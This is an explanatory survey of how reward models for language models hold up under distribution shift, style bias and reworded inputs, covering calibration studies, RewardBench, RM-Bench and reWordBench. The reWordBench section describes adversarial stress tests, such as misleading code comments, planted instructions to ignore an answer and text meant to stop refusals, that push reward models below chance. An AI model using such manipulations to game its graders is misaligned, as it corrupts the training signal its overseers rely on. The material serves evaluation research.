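# Tests of reward models under distribution shift

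## What happens to a reward model's accuracy and confidence when its inputs change?

A reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts, and developers use these scores as a stand-in for human judgement. People can compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers, but they cannot grade every answer produced during a training run. Developers therefore train the reward model on the human comparisons and use it to do the grading. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model, called the policy, towards answers with higher scores. Developers can also use reward models without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

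Distribution shift occurs when the prompts or answers a reward model scores in use differ from those in its training data. Data like the training data are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution. A shift can have an outside cause, such as users writing in a new language, but policy training also causes one. The labelled comparisons contain answers from particular language models at a particular moment, whereas the policy changes with every update, towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's answers. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its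 starting point, which slows the drift but does not stop it.

### How a reward model learns

Each training example holds a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

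The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the data. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference of 1.0 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to set a score above which an answer counts as good enough.

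Reward models come in several forms. A classifier reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers in text, after a prompt and sometimes after special training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but the trained policy still implies a score:

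r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained policy gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, and β is a constant the developers set. An answer gets a high DPO reward if training has made it much more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that many reward models, especially classifiers, still generalize unreliably when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

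### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 50%. Confidence is the probability, calculated from the two scores, that the higher-scoring answer is the better one, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 80% of comparisons right when its confidence is 80%.

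The usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the comparisons into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. For example, if the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0 in each of 100 comparisons, the model's confidence is 73% every time. If it gets 60 of them right, the gap is 13 percentage points, and if these 100 were the whole test set, the ECE would be 13%.

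Calibration doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It matters when someone uses the size of the scores, for example to send doubtful cases to a human. It can also matter in reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for software engineering agents, analyzes the case where the reward is the estimated probability that an attempt succeeds. The calibration error then multiplies the policy's gradient, so a systematic error in the probabilities becomes a systematic error in the updates.

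### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023, usually cited as Pikus et al.) measured accuracy and calibration while shifting prompts and answers separately. They tested one reward model, a version of the small DeBERTa-v3-large network that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human preferences. Their test data came from Summarize From Feedback, in which each prompt is a text and the two answers are competing summaries of it. The model had been trained on the same English dataset, so English counts as in-distribution.

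To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They tested one language at a time and averaged the results.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the answers lowered it by more than 6, close to a third of the model's margin over guessing. Results were nearly the same across the three languages. With translated answers, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

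Calibration improved when the prompts were translated, even though accuracy fell. LeVine and colleagues call the improvement very slight, but ECE fell by about a quarter. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have been about 87% in the original English, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. On that assumption, confidence dropped noticeably when the prompts were translated, which reduced accuracy only a little, and hardly changed when the answers were translated, which reduced accuracy much more.

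Translation can't be increased gradually, so for a second experiment the team scrambled the English text instead. They inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability step by step and repeating each setting ten times. At 25%, a sentence that asks whether a relationship can be fixed ends with "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased, and again it fell further for answers than for prompts. With lightly scrambled answers, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident and its ECE rose. With heavily scrambled answers, confidence also fell steeply, and calibration became better than on clean English. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it picks answers at random and reports 50% confidence each time. The dangerous shifts are the small ones,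 where the answers still look like normal text. The translation results fall in this range, since they resemble those at about 15% scrambling.

Even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence fell less than the team expected. This is a little disturbing for summaries, because whether a summary is faithful depends on the text it summarizes. A model that still picks the preferred summary when that text is gibberish is probably relying mostly on qualities of the summary itself, such as fluency.

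The study covers one reward model and one task. Its results vary little across three languages, but that doesn't show how other reward models would behave. Machine translation also adds noise. If it garbles the detail that made one summary better, the human label no longer fits the translated pair, and the translation causes some of the lost accuracy. Scrambling makes this problem worse. LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the labels still hold at high rates of scrambling, and they do not claim that random words represent any real-world shift. The most useful finding is probably the asymmetry between prompts and answers, because policy training changes the answers. But a trained policy drifts towards fluent text with high scores rather than towards French or scrambled text, and neither experiment covers that kind of shift.

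### Can the scores reveal the shift?

If confidence stays high on unfamiliar answers, some other warning would be useful. LeVine and colleagues borrowed one from image classification, the energy score, which needs only the model's outputs:

energy = −log(e^(r(x, y_0)) + e^(r(x, y_1)))

Here y_0 and y_1 are the two answers. A classifier's outputs tend to be large on inputs that resemble its training examples, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The hope was that reward scores would behave the same way.

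The energy score distinguished shifted comparisons from ordinary ones only weakly. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random shifted comparison as stranger than a random ordinary one, where 50% is chance. It was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% for both. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of one kind of comparison that is misclassified when the threshold is loose enough to recognize 95% of the other kind. It was 71% for translated prompts, 71% for translated answers and 60% for both. (The study's own per-language figures for prompts average 69%, so one of its numbers is slightly off.) A filter like this would be close to useless in practice. Detection improved as the scrambling grew heavier, and on scrambled text the energy score worked better than using low confidence as the alarm.

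The training loss may partly explain the weak result. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, while the energy score depends on their absolute level. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. The loss also doesn't tie the absolute level to how familiar the input is. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard classifier loss also leaves the absolute level free, and the energy score works tolerably well for classifiers.

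Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, treated each raw score from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, as the probability that a single answer was correct. The scores implied a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%. The model wasn't designed to output such a probability, so the test is harsh, but anyone who puts a threshold on raw scores makes the same mistake of relying on their absolute level.

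### DPO rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, asked whether the reward implied by DPO generalizes under distribution shift as well as a separately trained reward model. They trained both kinds on the same preference dataset, then tested them on held-out data from it and on five other datasets. They did this for three training sets and three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

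Separate reward models and DPO rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, averaging 76.6% and 76.7% over the nine combinations of base model and training set. On the other datasets they averaged 66.3% and 63.5%, and the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The clearest case is Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both scored 70.8% on familiar data, but on the other datasets the separate model scored 64.1% and the DPO reward 59.7%.

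The gap between the two kinds is smaller than the loss they share, which is ten points or more. Some of that loss may only mean that the other test sets are harder. It is possible to separate the two by holding the test set fixed and changing the training set, as in these figures for the separately trained Gemma-2B reward model:

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
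|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The accuracy a reward model loses on a new dataset depends on which datasets are involved. On HH-RLHF, a model trained elsewhere scores 12 to 16 points lower than one trained on HH-RLHF, and not far above chance. On Chatbot Arena, a model trained on UltraFeedback does no worse than one trained on Arena data, possibly because UltraFeedback is about fifteen times larger and draws on many sources. The source of the labels also changes between datasets, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback while humans labelled the other two. A reward model can therefore fail on HH-RLHF because the HH-RLHF annotators had different preferences, even if it can handle the text.

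Lin and colleagues also ran two cleaner tests. To test a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had compared. To test a shift in answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had Llama-3-8B write new answers, both before and after preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge. The second test resembles policy training much more closely than translation does. The DPO reward did worse than the separate model in both tests. One conjecture is that it did worse because DPO has to learn to produce good answers, which is harder than judging which of two answers is better.

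The pattern has exceptions. When the training set was Chatbot Arena, the DPO reward was slightly better on two of the chat datasets and better on average on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The experiments measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether either kind of reward model becomes overconfident.

### Calibration measurements from 2026

Work from 2026 fills part of that gap, though some of it involves no controlled shift. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, such as training many scoring layers and measuring how much they disagree. The models were trained on UltraFeedback or one of two other datasets, and their ECE on RewardBench mostly stayed below 10%, better than the DeBERTa model's 14.5% on familiar English. RewardBench differs from the training data, so some shift is present, but the team didn't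 control it or measure its effect. They had chosen settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 5% on UltraFeedback's own validation data, so calibration probably did get worse on RewardBench.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, computed expected calibration error (ECE) for the reward models on RewardBench 2, which offers four answers per prompt, and compared it with accuracy. They did not test shifted data. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strong overall, but weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that in such tasks a small error makes the whole answer wrong, so there is less information on which to base confidence.

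Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the shift that matters most for training, the change in the policy's own answers. The model they tested was built by their employer, FuturixAI. It is a 26-billion-parameter judge that takes a solution to a mathematics problem and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 answers from four other language models, and froze it. They then used it as the reward while training a small policy, and checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for another judge built on the same underlying model.

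This encouraging result changed with the difficulty of the problems. On the full training set, the judge was slightly underconfident. In a second run, which used only problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and ECE rose to 11%. The same frozen calibration erred in opposite directions depending on how many of the answers were right. The evidence covers one small policy and mathematics with checkable answers, so it supports few conclusions about preferences in open-ended writing.

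Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied the same problem across subjects by asking thirteen language models to state the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, from school mathematics to summarization. They then fitted a correction to the stated probabilities in one domain and applied it in another. Such a correction stretches or squeezes the probabilities without changing their order, so it can make them badly wrong without affecting how well the model ranks answers.

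The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), where lower is better. It is used because expected calibration error (ECE) can give a good score to a judge that outputs the same uninformative number every time. The eight main judges, all small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average uncorrected Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always outputting 50%.

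Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the domains are related. Any alarm built from scores, including the energy score, may therefore detect unusual inputs but cannot establish whether the probabilities are still right. However, a correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new domain had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for a correction carried over from the old domain.

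## Can a reward model pick the better answer when the difference is small or style misleads?

The experiments described so far changed a reward model's inputs and measured how much its accuracy fell. A benchmark instead gives many reward models the same comparisons, and its designers can choose pairs in which the better answer is hard to spot.

### RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first public toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Developers had mostly relied on the test sets of old preference datasets, where annotators often disagree. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The chosen answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one.

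| Section | Prompts | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong language model's answer against a weak one's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Two answers of similar quality, or a good answer against a polished one to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |

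Each section score is the reward model's accuracy on that section's pairs, except that the Reasoning score gives mathematics and code equal weight even though mathematics has fewer prompts. In 2024 the overall score was a weighted average of the four sections and a fifth section of older preference test sets, which had half the weight of each of the others.

The best open model at the time, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0% overall, with about 97% on both Chat and Reasoning but 76.8% on Chat Hard. Other models fell far below chance on the adversarial parts of Chat Hard, which come from LLMBar, a test designed to fool language models that act as judges. Starling-RM-34B, fifth among the open models overall, got 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs right, but only 31% of the pairs in which the rejected answer responded to a neighbouring prompt. A smaller model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, got 17% on a similar subset,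 so both models were systematically choosing good-looking answers to the wrong question.

These results are now out of date. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% overall and 91.0% on Chat Hard in a comparison by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 2026). The overall score leaves out the older test sets. Calculated the same way, ArmoRM's 2024 score would be 90.8%.

Lambert and colleagues call RewardBench's queries out-of-distribution, but they did not control what each model had trained on. Some of the models had trained on data from the older preference datasets, and the team warns that some may also have seen AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two chat collections that supply many of the prompts. A RewardBench score therefore can't be used to measure how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar data. Measuring that loss requires comparing models with known training sets, as Lin and colleagues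 did.

### How RM-Bench separates substance from style

RewardBench also shares a weakness with other early tests. In many of its pairs, a stronger language model wrote the chosen answer and a weaker one wrote the rejected answer. One Chat subset, for example, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. A reward model can rank such a pair correctly based on the stronger model's style, without detecting any error.

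Lambert and colleagues tried to keep length from giving away the better answer by making chosen answers similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. Length still affected some models' accuracy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench pairs by which answer was longer. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 got 95.1% right when the chosen answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. INF-ORM scored about 96% on both groups, so the second group isn't simply harder.

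Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, therefore built a test in which both answers usually come from the same model, GPT-4o. They also wanted scores that would better predict the quality of the trained policy. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four domains, and the method of producing a wrong answer depends on the domain:

- **Chat.** GPT-4o answers a factual question. The team then prompts it with 23 examples of corrupted sentences, so that it inserts an error into its own answer. Human annotators check that the original is right and the corrupted version is wrong.
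- **Mathematics and code.** GPT-4o answers each problem several times, and the team keeps one correct and one incorrect attempt. Answer keys and unit tests decide which is which.
- **Safety, harmless prompts.** Some prompts only sound alarming, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o writes the helpful chosen answer, and GPT-4o with instructions to be overcautious writes a refusal.
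- **Safety, harmful prompts.** GPT-4o writes the refusal, which is the chosen answer. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B writes the harmful one, so here the two answers come from different models.

GPT-4o then rewrites every answer in two ways. The original is detailed and uses Markdown (markup for headings, bold text and lists). One rewrite keeps the detail but drops the Markdown, and the other is a concise summary. In chat, the summaries average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the originals and the detailed versions without Markdown average between 350 and 490.

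The paper illustrates the problem using three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply 50.2% confidence that the correct answer is better than the short wrong one, and about 54% confidence that the longer wrong answer is better than the correct one.

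Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the correct answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy covers pairs in the same style, and Hard accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that scored answers only by how rich their style was would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

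The control is imperfect in chat, where the rejected answers are about 16% longer than the chosen ones even within the two detailed styles. The Normal pairs there therefore still contain a small length clue. In mathematics and code, the lengths nearly match.

### What the first results showed

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
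| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the best overall average of the models tested, at 70.1%, but its accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer (Hard accuracy) was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. That figure is for this one model, although the paper's abstract presents it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Over the 36 models in the full results, Hard accuracy averages about 44% and ranges from 15.5% to 69.6%.

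The safety pairs raise Skywork-Reward's overall Hard accuracy to 46.6%. It scored about 93% on those pairs, where the two answers differ plainly because one refuses and the other complies. Its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics, 30.7% in code and 33.9% in chat, where the errors are subtle. On these pairs, the model scored the more richly styled wrong answer higher about two times out of three.

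Nemotron-340B is far larger and scores qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues plotted these scores and found that correctness scores separated chosen from rejected answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

Reward models probably learn the preference for style from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Training turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

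### The opposite bias

SOLAR, a chat model scored by its DPO reward, has nearly the highest Hard accuracy, but it is not unusually good at finding errors. Its accuracy rises from Easy to Hard, so it does better when the correct answer is the plainer one. This is clearest in mathematics, where it scored 44.5% on Easy, 52.3% on Normal and 60.0% on Hard. Its accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, was barely above chance, so a preference for plain answers must explain most of its success on Hard.

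A large gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, in either direction, indicates style bias. Normal accuracy is the better guide to whether the model recognizes errors. InternLM2-7B-Reward recognized errors well in mathematics, scoring 75.5% on Easy, 71.6% on Normal and 67.0% on Hard.

In 2024 few reward models were biased towards plain answers, but newer models often favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

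The DeBERTa model performed at chance when answers were of ordinary length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models instead chose the short wrong answer more often once the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A small penalty for padding is reasonable, but a reward model for mathematics shouldn't prefer a wrong answer because it is shorter.

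Length and Markdown are only two of many surface features. In the same study, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Rewards also correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. RM-Bench can't detect this bias because GPT-4o wrote nearly all its answers.

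### DPO rewards against classifiers

RM-Bench also compares DPO rewards with classifier reward models. The team used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained with each method on 60,000 comparisons from one of four datasets. DPO came out ahead on average accuracy every time, by 2 to 5 points. The full results also split the comparison by difficulty:

| Training data | Classifier: Easy / Normal / Hard | DPO reward: Easy / Normal / Hard |
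|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |

The DPO rewards were better on Normal pairs in all four cases, so they recognized errors somewhat more often, but they were not consistently less biased by style. On Nectar, the DPO reward had a much larger gap between Easy and Hard pairs than the classifier, and on HH-RLHF its bias was the opposite of the classifier's.

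Liu and colleagues credit the reference model for the DPO reward's advantage over a classifier, since accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points without it. The drop shows that a DPO reward needs its reference model, but doesn't explain that advantage. Without the reference, the score is a sum of log-probabilities, which gets more negative with every extra token and so penalizes length, as Lambert and colleagues point out.

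Other evidence favours classifiers over DPO models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, separately trained reward models usually generalized better. On RewardBench's older preference datasets, most DPO models scored around 50%, while the best classifiers scored above 70%. These findings may be compatible with RM-Bench's, because RM-Bench mostly tests correctness and the older datasets record human taste. Still, I would not choose DPO rewards based on the RM-Bench comparison, because it covers four pairs of models from one series, all with average accuracy between 52% and 62%.

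### Hard accuracy in 2026

The best reward models now do far better on Hard pairs, though a high RewardBench score is no guarantee of it.

| Reward model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Generative | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B | Hybrid | 89.0% | 87.7% | 87.0% |

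INF-ORM, which scores 95.1% on RewardBench, scores below chance on Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) beats it by 25 points, after training on a curated set that, according to Wang and colleagues, contains 26 million comparisons. Accuracy on Hard also rises with model size in the Skywork series built on Qwen3, from 54.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% with 8 billion.

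F/S-RM, the model Wu and colleagues built, has almost no gap in accuracy between Easy and Hard. It takes both answers together as input and immediately picks one. If its confidence is low, it writes out its reasoning before deciding. When it reasons about every pair, its accuracy on Hard is 87.4%. With the immediate judgement alone, its accuracy is 81.5% on Hard and 79.4% on Easy, so reasoning can't fully explain the small gap. Processing the two answers together may help, as may the choice of training data.

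The more accurate, reasoned judgements take about 27 seconds each, compared with about 0.12 seconds for an immediate one, which is a serious drawback when policy training needs many thousands of judgements. The model also compares pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones, so it can't simply replace a classifier in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

### What debiasing achieves

Correcting an existing reward model takes fewer resources. The table shows several corrections to FsfairX, which Shinoda and colleagues tested, and to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, which Wang and colleagues retrained.

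| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, fitted length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
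| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

The fitted correction estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts that effect. It raises Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowers Easy accuracy by 29 points and Normal accuracy slightly, so it mostly replaces one bias with its opposite. The neuron edit, Shinoda and colleagues' own method, sets fewer than 2% of the model's neurons to their median values. On FsfairX, it avoids this trade-off mainly because it changes very little. On a smaller model, it raised Hard accuracy by 2 points.

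Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then retrained the model with weights meant to worsen its performance on Easy pairs and improve it on Hard ones. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14 points, while the overall average stayed level. Setting separate targets for each domain gave a smaller gain on Hard pairs but raised the average by 1.7 points. Because they set the targets using RM-Bench, part of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to set the targets, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first method and 4.3 points with the per-domain targets.

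*SteerRM* (2026) suppresses the features that track formatting, without retraining the reward model. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. Wang and colleagues quote a result for comparison in which Hard accuracy rose by 10.3 points, Easy fell by 5.5 and Normal hardly changed. Normal scores stay nearly constant across these methods, which suggests that the methods make a reward model less responsive to style but not much better at finding errors. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the reasoning models improved on both.

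Fein and colleagues removed a single direction associated with length from each reward model's internal activity. They tested the change on school mathematics problems, with a policy writing 64 answers to each. The average correlation between length and reward fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the top-scoring answer rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had been reducing accuracy only slightly on these problems.

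*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only a reward model's final scoring layer and picks which biases to correct for each new dataset without preference labels. Across five reward models, average Hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, though the main comparison doesn't report how accuracy on Easy pairs changed. On human votes from Chatbot Arena where style conflicts with the preferred answer, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%. The correction therefore removes most of the systematic error there but leaves the models at about chance.

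## Does a reward model keep its preference when the wording changes?

RM-Bench changes the style of each answer separately, so style can favour either one. Researchers can also reword a whole comparison in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, then check whether the reward model still picks that answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to items from RewardBench. Most leave the text readable, unlike the heavy scrambling in the 2023 study.

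### The transformations

Nine controlled transformations put the text into a fixed template. One adds ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer, and another puts spaces around every punctuation mark. A harsher one copies the chosen answer above the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. Two others encode the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher and add an explanation of the cipher.

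Ten naturalistic transformations imitate the noise of ordinary use. One paraphrases the prompt and answers with Llama-3-70B, another machine-translates them into Spanish and back five times, and a third converts them to speech and transcribes the audio. Others add typos, delete a word, or replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. In one paraphrased item, the answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".

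The remaining nine transformations are specific to a domain. For Python code, one renames variables and removes unnecessary spaces, and another adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct answer and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. For mathematics, one swaps the formats the two answers use for their results. Four more surround harmful requests with text meant to stop a language model from refusing, to test whether the reward model still prefers the refusal.

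A reward model could reasonably give a lower score to an answer wrapped in quotation marks because it looks worse, so a change in the raw score is not always an error. But if both answers get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher, so Wu and colleagues mainly compare accuracy before and after each transformation. Raw scores often changed a lot even when accuracy stayed steady. The researchers warn that these changes could destabilize reinforcement learning, in which case the accuracy figures understate the problem.

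### How far accuracy falls

The team tested seven classifier reward models and three generative ones, all ranked in the RewardBench top ten for their type in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the transformations for two classifiers and one generative model, Skywork-Critic.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
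|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled:* quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Chosen answer above the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Prompt in cipher (13-letter shift) | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |
| *Naturalistic:* keyboard typos | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
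| *Domain-specific:* minified code | 93% → 91% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 96% |
| Misleading code comments | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Swapped answer formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |

The effects varied widely within each group. Averaged over all ten models, five of the nine controlled transformations lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, while the other four lowered it by 11 to 26. Misleading comments lowered it by 59 points and left eight of the ten models below chance. The texts placed around harmful requests hardly affected some models, but one of these texts lowered the 70-billion-parameter Self-taught-evaluator's accuracy from 91% to 8%. Neither large models nor generative ones reliably avoided such drops.

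All three of these models lost more accuracy on fluent paraphrases than on text with typos in about 30% of the words, even though people would find the paraphrases much easier to read.

The classifier with the highest original accuracy of the seven was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that RewardBench may not rank reward models correctly. But four of the classifiers started within about a point of each other on the full set, so even a small change could reorder them, which weakens this evidence. The results for QRM-Llama3.1-8B also look odd. It was in RewardBench's top ten, yet it scored only 71% on the original items here and improved under many transformations, so the team may not have run it as its developers intended.

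### The answer format in RewardBench's mathematics items

Swapping the formats exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct answer gave its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer gave its result under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could get all of these items right just by scoring the boxed answer higher.

The flaw comes from how Lambert and colleagues built the pairs. They took the correct answers from the reference solutions of a mathematics dataset and the wrong ones from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, and the two sources used different formats.

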